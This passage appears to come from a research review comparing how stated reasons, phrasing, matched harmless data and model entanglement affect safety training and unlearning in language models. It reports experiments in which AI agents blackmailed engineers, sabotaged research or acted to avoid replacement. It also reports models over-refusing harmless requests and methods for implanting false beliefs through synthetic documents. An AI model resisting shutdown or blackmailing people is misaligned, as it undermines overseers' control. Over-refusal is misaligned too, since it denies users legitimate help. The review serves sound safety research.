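The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. In the supervised stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers asked it to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then to rewrite the answer accordingly. They did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones. In the wifi example, the rewritten answer says that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might bring legal trouble.

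In the reinforcement learning stage, the new model wrote pairs of answers, and another model judged which answer in each pair fitted a principle better. The researchers used these judgements, together with human ratings of helpfulness, to train a preference model that scores answers. They then rewarded the new model for answers that scored highly.

Too much training on this reward made some models overly harsh, and made some add the same comforting language to most of their answers to harmful prompts, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea, gave its reasons, and then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were. Bai and colleagues attribute this to over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a model's score after the score has stopped tracking quality. Boilerplate can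 therefore come from the reward as well as from the wording of examples, and a model that explains its objections can still produce it.

Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, used many principles instead of one when labelling, and made the labels less confident. All three remedies seemed to help, but the researchers judged this by reading samples. The remedies also changed the content of the principles and the strength of the training signal.

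The paper is also weak evidence that explained refusals are better. Crowdworkers preferred the new model, but they had been instructed to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. In a separate test, asking for a criticism before each rewrite made small models' rewrites less harmful but made no noticeable difference in large models. The criticisms never entered the training data, so this test doesn't show whether models learn more from examples that contain reasons.

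### Responses with and without ethical deliberation

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case that stated reasons matter more than phrasing. In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces, where they acted on their own through email and other tools. Some blackmailed an engineer to prevent their shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 did this because nearly all its safety training consisted of ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar setting it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters, including those in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

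The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on different datasets.

| Added training data | Size | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping only responses that resist the temptation | about 30M tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical deliberation in the responses | about 30M tokens | about 3% |
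| More data of the same kind | about 85M tokens | about 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3M tokens | about 1% |

To get more deliberation in the responses, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt during generation and deleted it before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The responses in both datasets resist the temptation, so the drop from 15% to 3% can't come from teaching the model to make a different choice.

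Both datasets contain reasons, though. In one sample response from the weaker dataset, the model declines to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its own integrity. In the sample from the better dataset, the model weighs its obligations at greater length and also plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. Cutting every dataset to 8,000 transcripts gave similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference. But the responses differed in substance as well as in wording and amount of reasoning.

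In the difficult advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. For example, a power grid's security architect asks how much the grid's automated defences should be able to do without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains that the decision belongs with people who know the grid, and suggests how they might reach it. Although these conversations look nothing like the tests, 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The resulting model also scored better on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like dilemmas, reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

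This result supports teaching general principles, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because the advice data also changed who faced the dilemma, which topics came up and how carefully Claude edited the responses. Two ablations help narrow down the cause. To build the dataset, Claude drafted a user's prompt, revised it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Skipping the prompt revision raised the rate of unethical actions to 2%, an increase within the margin of error, while skipping the answer rewrite raised it to 19%, close to the model's starting rate.

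The prompt revision aimed partly to remove recurring patterns, such as users introducing themselves by name. Its small effect suggests that repeated wording in prompts is not a major cause of this kind of misbehaviour, though stock phrases in the *answers* could still matter. The tests also count only harmful actions, not false refusals. For false refusals, the best evidence that reasons matter is still Kim and Kim's finding that request-specific rationales work better than generic ones.

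Rewriting the answers mattered a great deal, but a rewrite that makes an answer fit the constitution better can change the advice, the tone and the level of detail as well as the reasons. "Quality" is a fair name for all of these together, but a developer can't tell from it which one to copy.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories can show a character's reasons as well as its actions. A large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In an appendix, the researchers report that the rate fell from over 60% to 25% with more than 300 million tokens. They are unsure what makes the stories effective, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

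A last experiment kept the users' harmful requests the same but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, but its performance on the three tests improved somewhat faster during reinforcement learning. No reasons were added, so the extra variety must have helped on its own.

### Teaching a spec before the demonstrations

The same demonstrations can fit several motives, just as the training pictures of stars and moons fitted several rules. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried to establish the intended motive before the model saw any demonstrations. They had a model generate varied documents discussing a written spec, trained a pretrained model on those documents, and then fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrate the intended behaviour. The document stage is called *midtraining* because it comes between pretraining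 and fine-tuning. Three of the five researchers also worked on *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two studies are not independent.

The clearest demonstration comes from Li and colleagues, who wrote a set of conversations in which the assistant states preferences such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One spec explained these preferences by the value of affordable things, and another by a fondness for American culture. The researchers trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

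Since the fine-tuning data were identical, their phrasing cannot explain the difference. It must come from the documents, which differed in content as well as wording. Another possible explanation is that documents praising affordability make a model favour cheap things whether or not it sees the cheese conversations. Li and colleagues found a weaker effect without those conversations, which suggests that the two stages reinforce each other.

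They then tested models as company email agents that could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. The spec for this experiment included an explanation of how fear of termination can distort judgement. Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning alone reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively, even though its examples included written reasoning about the spec. Reasons inside the examples were therefore not enough for the first model, at least with that amount of data. In the second model, fine-tuning on enough reasoned examples eventually matched the combined approach, with both rates close to zero.

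The study's most useful experiment for writers compares three specs built on the same five rules. The first gives only the rules. The second also explains the values behind each rule, and the third instead adds detailed subrules until it is as long as the second. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

Both additions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules. Explanations were better than subrules at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify harmful actions. The first Qwen model did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For the second, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Because the explanations and subrules were matched in length, length alone can't explain the difference between them on this measure. But the comparison doesn't separate reasons from phrasing, because explanations and subrules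 say different things. The subrule results also show that developers can improve behaviour by covering more cases.

### When demonstrations contradict the reasons

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how far such effects hold up. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs. Some models read documents about clerks who follow a Charter, a list of rules about who qualifies and whose turn it is. Others read about clerks who maximise profit, and control models read unrelated text. The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples of the task in which following the Charter and maximising profit meant choosing the same crew, and tested them on cases where the choices differed.

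The researchers also replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which only one of the two motives led to the demonstrated answer. The table shows how often their largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, chose the Charter's crew after training on 190 million tokens of documents.

| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
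| Unrelated (control) | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| About profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined the outcome, as in the cheese experiment. A few contradictory examples then undid most of the effect. Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal in both directions, which slightly overstates it, because the model that had read about profit still chose the most profitable crew a little more often than the Charter's choice, by 46% to 38%. In conversation, the Charter model trained on contradictory examples still explained and endorsed the Charter about as well as the one trained without them, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

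The reversal is less surprising given the training loss. Profit explains all 8,192 examples in the contaminated set, while the Charter explains only 98% of them, so fitting the data closely favors profit. The experiment shows that demonstrations override stated principles when the two conflict, which is a serious problem for any developer whose data contain a few errors. It doesn't show that principles fail when the demonstrations agree with them.

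Two further tests give weaker support to the case for reasons. Baines and colleagues left two of the Charter's seven rules out of the examples, although the documents covered all seven. After training on examples that always followed the Charter, the largest model applied the missing rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control. A 27-billion-parameter model applied them 37% of the time, compared with 26%. Models thus followed a rule unreliably when the documents described it but no examples demonstrated it.

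The researchers also removed worked cases from the documents. For example, one memo about a tie-break applies the procedure to four crews, with figures, while its replacement describes the tie-break and its purpose without working through a decision. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on the usual mixture of both kinds chose the Charter's crew in 65% of the conflicting cases, compared with 22% for the control. Training on the same number of tokens of descriptions alone raised the figure to only 37%, about a third of the benefit. A Charter of tie-breaks is a demanding test, though, because its rules can't be worked out from general principles. Someone who understands honesty can work out that blackmail is wrong, but not that a crew with more deferrals goes first.

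Some of their ablations came close to varying wording alone. In the main experiments, the assistant's answers followed one fixed format. Writing ten differently worded answers for each prompt template made no major difference to the effect of midtraining. Neither did adding short remarks around the answers, whether neutral ("AI dispatch clerk online.") or appealing to the Charter. These results suggest that phrasing matters little for which motive a model adopts. But a brief appeal to the Charter is also a stated reason, though a thin one, and it didn't help either. The answers were choices of crew rather than refusals, so the tests have little bearing on whether stock refusals cause false refusals.

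Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models, rebuilding the parts that were not public. For a trait $T$, such as favouring affordable things, they calculated

$$\big[T(M,F)-T(0,F)\big]-\big[T(M,0)-T(0,0)\big],$$

where $M$ means midtraining on the spec, $F$ means fine-tuning on the cheese conversations, and 0 means that the model skipped that stage. If the documents make a model favour cheap things whatever follows, both brackets are equal and the result is zero. A positive result means that midtraining changes what the model learns from the conversations. Of the twelve results, from six models and two values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the value was 0.16 for the American spec and −0.04 for the affordability spec. The mechanism that Li and colleagues proposed seems to be real but unreliable, at least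 with small models and this little data.

The reduction in harmful behaviour by email agents held up better. Baines and colleagues obtained nearly the same figures from the released models and from models they trained themselves. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, the rate of harmful behaviour in one Qwen model rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without midtraining. When 20% of the examples contradicted the spec, the rate reached 67%, the same as in the original model, although fine-tuning without midtraining still gave a worse result.

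They also found that midtraining had much less influence when reinforcement learning replaced supervised examples. Models sometimes quoted the Charter in their reasoning but then picked the most profitable crew. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that the benefits of constitutional documents persisted through reinforcement learning that targeted harmlessness. Both results may be right, since Anthropic's rewards favored the same behavior as its documents, while the rewards in the shipping task were equally compatible with profit.

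As a side effect, the models that read about the Charter or profit refused somewhat more harmless XSTest prompts than the original model and followed formatting instructions slightly less well. Their general knowledge barely changed. The study used a single training run for most conditions. Baines and colleagues expect that companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

### Varied documents and varied wording

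Developers who use synthetic documents put much effort into making them diverse. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on documents asserting false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of prompts used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, the documents were paraphrases of one description.

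Diversity made little difference when the researchers asked the model directly about the fact. But it greatly improved the model's answers to indirect questions, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which hotter ovens would affect. Paraphrases were therefore enough to teach the model the claim, but not enough for it to connect the claim with other knowledge.

This experiment did not isolate the effect of wording, because each new generation prompt changed the situation as well as the sentences. An article about oven repairs, for example, states consequences that no paraphrase of "cakes bake at 450°F" contains. This suggests that, for someone writing constitutional data, ten different settings are more useful than ten rewordings.

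In other ablations, Slocum and colleagues made narrower changes to the documents. Replacing invented people and institutions with famous ones, or removing them all, made no difference to what the model believed. Making the documents more realistic strengthened belief much less than making them consistent and direct. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Overall, models were more sensitive to the documents' claims than to how authoritative or natural the documents sounded.

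Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught the constitution better than conversations with the same content, and cite Slocum and colleagues for a similar result. But Slocum and colleagues found this only when training ignored the user's side of the conversation, as it usually does. When the model learned to predict both sides, conversations worked as well as documents. Part of the apparent advantage of documents may therefore be that more of their text counts towards the loss.

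Training on the documents also tended to make the model bring up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions, unless Slocum and colleagues marked the documents with a special prefix and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

### Whether condemning a behaviour teaches it

Explaining why something is wrong usually requires mentioning it, which could backfire. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on insecure code. One version presented the code as a correct solution, and another added warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The model then wrote code for ordinary tasks.

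| Training data | Insecure code in outputs |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 16.7% |
| Insecure code without warnings | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings gave almost no protection, and the model trained on them included the warning in every output. Because the training loss covers every token, a model trained on warnings followed by bad code learns to write both.

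Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what follows a context and not why it appeared there. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one small model and one kind of content. The rates are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each condition may have had as few as 30 outputs. If so, the descriptions without code led to ten insecure outputs and the untrained model produced five. That difference is too small to show that merely describing a flaw teaches it.

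A much larger experiment supports the opposite conclusion. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with synthetic documents making up about 1% of the data. In one set of documents, AIs in high-stakes situations chose the safe action, and the text discussed why they avoided the alternative. Training on this set reduced unsafe choices on a multiple-choice test from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Documents in which AIs chose the unsafe action raised the rate on the first test to 51% and left it at 40% on the questions without documents.

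Discussing a bad option is therefore not enough to teach it. The two studies agree if what matters is the behaviour shown in an example. Enkhbayar's warnings accompany complete insecure code, while the safe AIs in the documents by Tice and colleagues consider a harmful action and do something else. But the two sets of documents in the Tice experiment differ in both the action and the reasons given for it, so the experiment can't show that the reasons contributed anything.

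Denials of facts may be riskier than stories about choices. Baines and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, *Negation Neglect*, as evidence that models can learn imperfectly from documents containing negations. The Charter documents used by Baines and colleagues never mention the profit rule to reject it. Kutasov and colleagues likewise told the model writing their documents not to quote any AI behaving badly. These precautions are sensible, but as a result neither project tested whether condemning the rule or the behavior would have done harm.

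### An experiment that would separate reasons from phrasing

None of these studies varied only the reasons in a set of examples. A suitable experiment would use the same requests in every version of the data, with the same decision to answer or decline each one. The researchers would then vary two parts of the responses independently.

The experiments would use responses that contain either the reason that belongs to the request, a reason taken from another request, or an equally long neutral description of the subject. Swapping reasons between responses keeps exactly the same sentences in the dataset, so its length, vocabulary and amount of repetition stay the same and only the connection between request and reason disappears. The neutral descriptions are necessary because mismatched reasons might do damage simply by being nonsense.

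The phrasing around the reason would vary in two ways. In one version, every response would use the same opening and sentence pattern, and in the other, these would differ from response to response. This gives six datasets:

| | Matching reason | Mismatched reason | Neutral description |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated phrasing | A | B | C |
| Varied phrasing | D | E | F |

If reasons matter more, A should beat B and C by a wide margin, D should beat E and F, and A and D should be close. If repeated phrases cause the problem, each dataset in the lower row should beat the one above it. Reasons and phrasing could also both matter, or varied phrasing might help only where a reason is missing. The calculation that Baines and colleagues used for the cheese experiment would detect this, with phrasing and reasons in place of midtraining and fine-tuning.

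Each model would need tests on harmful requests, pseudo-harmful requests, general ability and unfamiliar situations such as the email agent's. Several training runs per dataset would show how much of any difference is noise. The researchers should also repeat the comparison with more data, since reasons might help a model reach the same result with fewer examples. Kim and Kim's comparison of generic and request-specific rationales is the closest experiment so far, but the request-specific rationales named the act, which changed the vocabulary of the responses as well as their reasons.

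## The case that comparison data and prior knowledge matter more than wording

Some researchers argue that the effects of safety training depend less on how the safety examples are phrased, or the reasons they give, than on the surrounding training data and what the model already knows. In their view, a model learns what to refuse from the contrast between harmful and harmless requests in its training mix, and unlearning damages whatever the model stores close to the knowledge being removed. Wording would then matter only as far as it changes that contrast or how close other knowledge is to the target.

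### What remains of a harmful request

Most of the content of a harmful request is harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* gives the example of a user who wants help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Making a video is harmless, and so is the phrase "Can you help me". If the model is trained to refuse the request, it may learn to associate these harmless parts with refusal too. The paper calls them *refusal triggers*.

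To extract the harmless events, they gave each harmful request to GPT-4o and asked it to list those events, then rewrite the request with the events intact and the harm removed. They checked each result by sending it back to GPT-4o, and repeated the extraction if the model declined to answer. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents "legally and securely".

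GPT-4o then reworded each remnant at three levels. Level 1 keeps every entity, event and action and changes only the words. Level 2 may drop one of them, and level 3 may drop any number. At level 3, the filing cabinet request becomes "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment".

The training loss combines refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to harmless ones:

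$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(x_h, y_{\text{refusal}}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(x_b, y_{\text{answer}}).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the model learns only from refusals. With $\alpha = 0.2$, each harmless example has four times the weight of a harmful one. The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning on a version of Llama 3 that other developers had "uncensored". For Llama 2, they used a variant in which each refusal follows a short affirmative opening. The table shows how often the models refused the remnants before training and after training with $\alpha = 0.2$.

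| Test requests | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original remnants | 3.63% | 71.37% | 22.18% | 66.94% |
| Level 1 | 3.23% | 70.56% | 16.63% | 66.13% |
| Level 2 | 3.21% | 64.26% | 14.86% | 62.25% |
| Level 3 | 2.01% | 45.38% | 3.21% | 31.73% |

Changing the words while keeping the content (level 1) lowered refusals by less than one percentage point in both models. Removing content lowered them much more. These results are hard to explain if the models only memorised exact phrases. The models could still be reacting to single words, because the published level 1 example keeps "filing cabinet" and "documents".

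Some of the decline in refusals also existed before the training. Llama 2 was already much less inclined to refuse level 3 requests than the original remnants, which accounts for more than half of its 35-point drop. Correcting for the same earlier difference in Llama 3 removes less than 2 of its 26 points. With no harmless examples ($\alpha = 1$), Llama 3 refused at least 96% of the requests at every level, so the differences between levels almost vanished.

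The researchers also compared the models' activations. Among everyday requests from the Koala benchmark, those that Llama 2 refused were closer to the refusal triggers than those it answered. Two requests can have similar activations because they share words or a subject, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

### Matched and generic harmless examples

A toy model shows why the choice of harmless examples could matter so much. Let $c = 1$ if a request is about office documents and $h = 1$ if its intent is harmful, and let the probability of refusal be

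$$\sigma(b + w_c c + w_h h),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The harmful examples all have $c = h = 1$. If the harmless examples are about other subjects, they have $c = h = 0$, and nothing in the data distinguishes the subject from the intent. Training that starts from zero then raises $w_c$ and $w_h$ equally, and a harmless request about office documents ends up on the boundary, with a refusal probability of one half. If the harmless examples are about office documents too, only $h$ separates the two groups, and the model learns to answer such requests.

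The idea is not new. The training data for Refusal Tokens in 2024 already included contrast examples, which resemble requests the model should decline but deserve an answer. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, the researchers built their harmless data directly from the harmful requests. They trained on 248 matched examples, made from the refusal triggers, and compared the result with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. These are the results for Llama 3 after ordinary fine-tuning:

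| Benchmark | Before training | Generic data | Matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusals of harmless requests* | | | |
| Koala (everyday requests) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| *Successful harmful requests* | | | |
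| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

Matched data reduced refusals on every harmless benchmark, using about one ninetieth as many examples. But it also increased successful harmful requests on SORRY-Bench nearly sixfold, though from a very low level. A Qwen model showed the same pattern, with refusals on GSM-8K falling from 30.4% to 0%.

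The paper says its method brings refusals below the level before safety training, but its own figures contradict this. Llama 3 refused more than it had originally on all five harmless benchmarks, and Qwen refused more on four and tied at zero on the fifth. In two further experiments with other training methods, refusals fell below the starting level in only two of ten comparisons. The combined score is also unreliable, so the individual benchmarks are a safer guide. The paper defines the score as a mean, but in the main experiment it is the sum of two means, and the same untrained Llama 3 model scores 89.95 in one table and 70.72 in another.

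Both halves of the table come from a search for stock refusal phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. The drop in the refusal rate on GSM-8K from 95.75% to 0.99% shows that the model stopped refusing mathematics problems, but not that it solved them.

The run with generic data also had unusually bad results. Kim and Kim mixed refusals with only 1,024 ordinary instructions, and their Qwen model still solved 76% of GSM8K problems after training on full refusals. In the refusal-trigger study, Llama 3 refused no mathematics problems when it was trained on generic data with reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning. Generic harmless examples therefore don't normally make a model refuse school mathematics, and something else in the fine-tuning setup must have contributed. The researchers suggest that matched data helps most in technical subjects because words such as "inject" and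 "drop" have both harmful and harmless uses. That might explain the results for database queries, but not those for mathematics.

Matched data helps more consistently on requests that look dangerous. With reinforcement learning, it reduced refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench from 67% to 18% and on OR-Bench from 98.48% to 57.09%. But the share of harmful requests that succeeded on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.22% to 25.33%, which many developers would consider too high.

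The matched examples differ from Alpaca in number and source as well as subject. To isolate the effect of closeness to the harmful requests, the researchers also made harmless training data from the level 2 and level 3 rewordings. Refusals on Koala rose from 21.11% with the original remnants to 54.56% at level 2 and 60.34% at level 3, while the share of harmful requests that succeeded on SORRY-Bench fell from 7.95% to 3.46% and 4.23%. Dropping at most one element per example thus removed nearly all the advantage over generic data. Some of this looks like a general change in caution, since the two error rates mostly moved in opposite directions.

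There is no result for training data at level 1. Such a result would have shown whether harmless examples must share the words of the harmful requests or only their content, which is what a developer concerned with wording most needs to know.

Comparison data can't account for everything. When Kim and Kim removed the refusal statements but kept the harmless examples fixed, false refusals still became much rarer. No experiment has varied the refusal wording and the harmless examples independently, so nobody knows whether stock refusals would still increase false refusals in a dataset with well-matched harmless requests.

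### Which retained questions suffer most

In unlearning, the retain set does the job of the harmless examples. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, measured which retained questions lose most when a model forgets particular people. Their main experiment removed facts about ten public figures, such as J. K. Rowling, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then tested three groups of questions about other subjects:

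- questions about people in the same profession, such as Mark Twain;
- questions about people closely linked to the target, such as the actress Emma Watson;
- questions with the same sentence structure as those in the forget set, such as "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

To measure structure, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates and titles with a placeholder and counted the edits $d$ needed to turn one question into another. The similarity of two masked questions is

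$$1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $|s|$ is the length of a question. Questions in the same-structure group score at least 0.75 against a cluster in the forget set, while those in the other groups score 0.4 or less. Chang and Lee also ran the test on the invented authors of TOFU, where links between people don't exist. They adjusted each unlearning method to reach a similar level of forgetting.

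Besides gradient ascent and NPO, the experiments included two methods that train the model to say "I don't know", either directly or by teaching it to prefer that reply to the correct answer. The table shows what share of its original score each group lost, calculated from the reported scores.

| Method | Real people: profession | Real people: linked | Real people: structure | TOFU: domain | TOFU: structure |
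|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 43% | 42% | 51% | 42% | 35% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% | 61% | 61% |
| "I don't know" | 74% | 72% | 77% | 71% | 64% |
| Preference for "I don't know" | 70% | 76% | 82% | 55% | 42% |

On questions about real people, scores fell most for the same-structure group under all four methods. Chang and Lee report the same result for TOFU, but in their appendix, scores for other questions in the domain fell more under three methods and about the same under NPO. This reversal may be noise, since the TOFU groups contain only 34 questions each, but it means that only the data on real people support the claim about structure. Even in those data, scores for the other groups fell by at least 42%, and the extra loss associated with structure was about 3.5 to 12.5 percentage points.

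The result for real people is consistent with the surface-cue explanation, but it could also come from how the model stores facts. A model that forgets when Rowling was born also forgets when Mandela was born, although the two have little in common apart from the question asked about them. Masking leaves the word "born" in place, and questions that match this closely nearly always ask for the same kind of fact. A model might store dates of birth in a similar way for everyone.

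Chang and Lee's paraphrase test supports this second reading. They reworded each question in three ways and repeated the measurement. The questions that originally matched the forget set still lost more than the others, by 2 to 9 percentage points depending on the method. If the damage were tied to the sentence pattern, rewording should have prevented much of it. Chang and Lee accept that semantic relationships play a part but still treat syntax as the main driver.

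Another of their tests, however, suggests that similarity of subject did not drive the damage. The forget set was about people, but under gradient ascent, same-structure questions about people lost 51%, while those about companies lost 84%. The model had known the companies less well to begin with, which may have made that knowledge more fragile. The figures also need checking, because gradient ascent and NPO have identical scores in all four categories other than people.

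*Rethinking Benign Relearning* gives the surface-cue explanation some independent support. It reports that harmless fine-tuning data restore forgotten content mainly when they share its syntax, even if the topic is different. To separate the effect of syntax from that of the kind of fact, a test would need questions that ask for a date of birth in an unrelated form, and "When was X...?" questions that ask for something else.

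### Choosing the retain set

Chang and Lee next used each group as the retain set, and the choice could have a large effect. With gradient ascent and ordinary training on the retained questions, the model's score on same-structure questions was 0.24 when the retain set came from the same profession, 0.29 when it came from linked people and 0.54 when it had the same structure. The score was 0.38 without any retain set, so the same-profession and linked-people sets did worse than none, at a slightly lower level of forgetting.

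No retain set was best for everything. In the same runs, the set of linked people protected the other two groups better than the same-structure set did. With NPO and the same kind of retain training, the two sets hardly differed on any group. Averaged across methods, the same-structure set protected questions of its own kind best and did about as well as the other sets elsewhere. If a forget set repeats a question form, developers should therefore include that form with other subjects in the retain set. This finding resembles the result for refusal triggers, where harmless examples helped because they shared content with the harmful ones.

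The number of retained examples seems to matter less than their kind. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports an experiment that cut a retain set from 500 WikiText passages to 25, repeating them to keep the total number of presentations constant. The model's MMLU score went from 56.56% to 56.03%, with no steady decline in between. Scores on some narrower tests changed more, in both directions, so the result applies to general ability and not to every neighbouring subject. *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* proposes retrieving suitable forget and retain data automatically, starting from the output that a developer wants to prevent.

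### How the model stores what it knows

A linear model shows why closeness to the forget set should matter. Gradient ascent on a deleted example $x_f$ moves the weights along $x_f$ by some amount $\delta$. The prediction for a retained example $x_q$ then shifts by $\delta\langle x_q, x_f\rangle$, where the angle brackets measure how much the two examples overlap. If the model had fitted $x_q$ exactly, its squared error is now

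$$\delta^2\langle x_q, x_f\rangle^2.$$

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves that when a model forgets one example, doubling that example's overlap with another quadruples, to leading order, the excess error on the other compared with retraining. This holds whatever causes the overlap. If a network represents two sentences similarly because of their grammar, forgetting one will damage the other just as it would if they shared a topic. Wording can therefore act through the model's representations, so explanations based on wording and on representations can both be right.

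Researchers call two subjects *entangled* when a network represents or processes them with shared structure. Earlier evidence that entanglement makes unlearning harder, such as the tests on image classifiers in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), came from comparing different forget and retain sets, which could have differed in ways besides entanglement. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and changed the model.

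Researchers trained six small models, with 254 million parameters each, on the same English Wikipedia articles. They wanted the models to forget biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. Their procedure let biology articles update only these components, and made the model predict a tenth of the other articles without them. The share of training steps that used this procedure ranged from 0 to 100% across the six models. Biology was further separated from everything else in models that used it for more steps, according to three measures of distance between activations.

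Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage to retained knowledge at the same level of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. With a weighted form of gradient ascent and with RMU, the damage was about four times lower in the most separated models than in the most entangled one. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their original values, it was 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error bars. Results were similar for medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects nearest to biology, except that RMU did too little damage there to show a clear order among the models.

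The forget set was the same for every model, so its wording can't have caused any of these differences. A factor of four is a large effect for one property of the model. But Wybitul and colleagues point out that their procedure may have changed more than entanglement. They also imposed much larger differences than a developer is likely to find between ordinary models. Because they never varied the wording, the experiment doesn't show how much a better forget set could help the entangled model. A developer with a finished model can rewrite the forget set far more easily than they can retrain the model.

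### Frequent and popular facts

Some facts appear thousands of times in a model's training data and others only once. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, some of which appeared ten times as often as others. They then trained the models to unlearn questions and answers about either the frequent or the rare people. In the smallest model, accuracy on those questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when asked to complete a biography instead, the model reproduced about 20 percentage points more of the facts about the frequent people, so it had retained facts that the questions no longer elicited.

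The measured collateral damage also depended on the test. Accuracy on questions about people outside the forget set fell by 25%, but accuracy on their biographies fell by only 10%. The test also mattered for OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. It got worse at answering questions in free text as unlearning continued, but its scores on short versions of two multiple-choice benchmarks did not fall. In OLMo-7B too, frequent facts were harder to remove for the same loss of other abilities.

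The GPT-2 experiment varied wording along with frequency. Krishnan and colleagues drew a new sentence template for each extra copy of a biography, so people who appeared more often also appeared in more varied sentences. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2026) suggests that this variety matters. Its models learned the same invented facts from either one description or three paraphrases each. Facts with several paraphrases were harder to remove, but also easier to preserve when they belonged to the retain set. The apparent effect of prior knowledge may therefore partly reflect the wording of earlier training texts, although three descriptions also give a model more text about each fact than one does.

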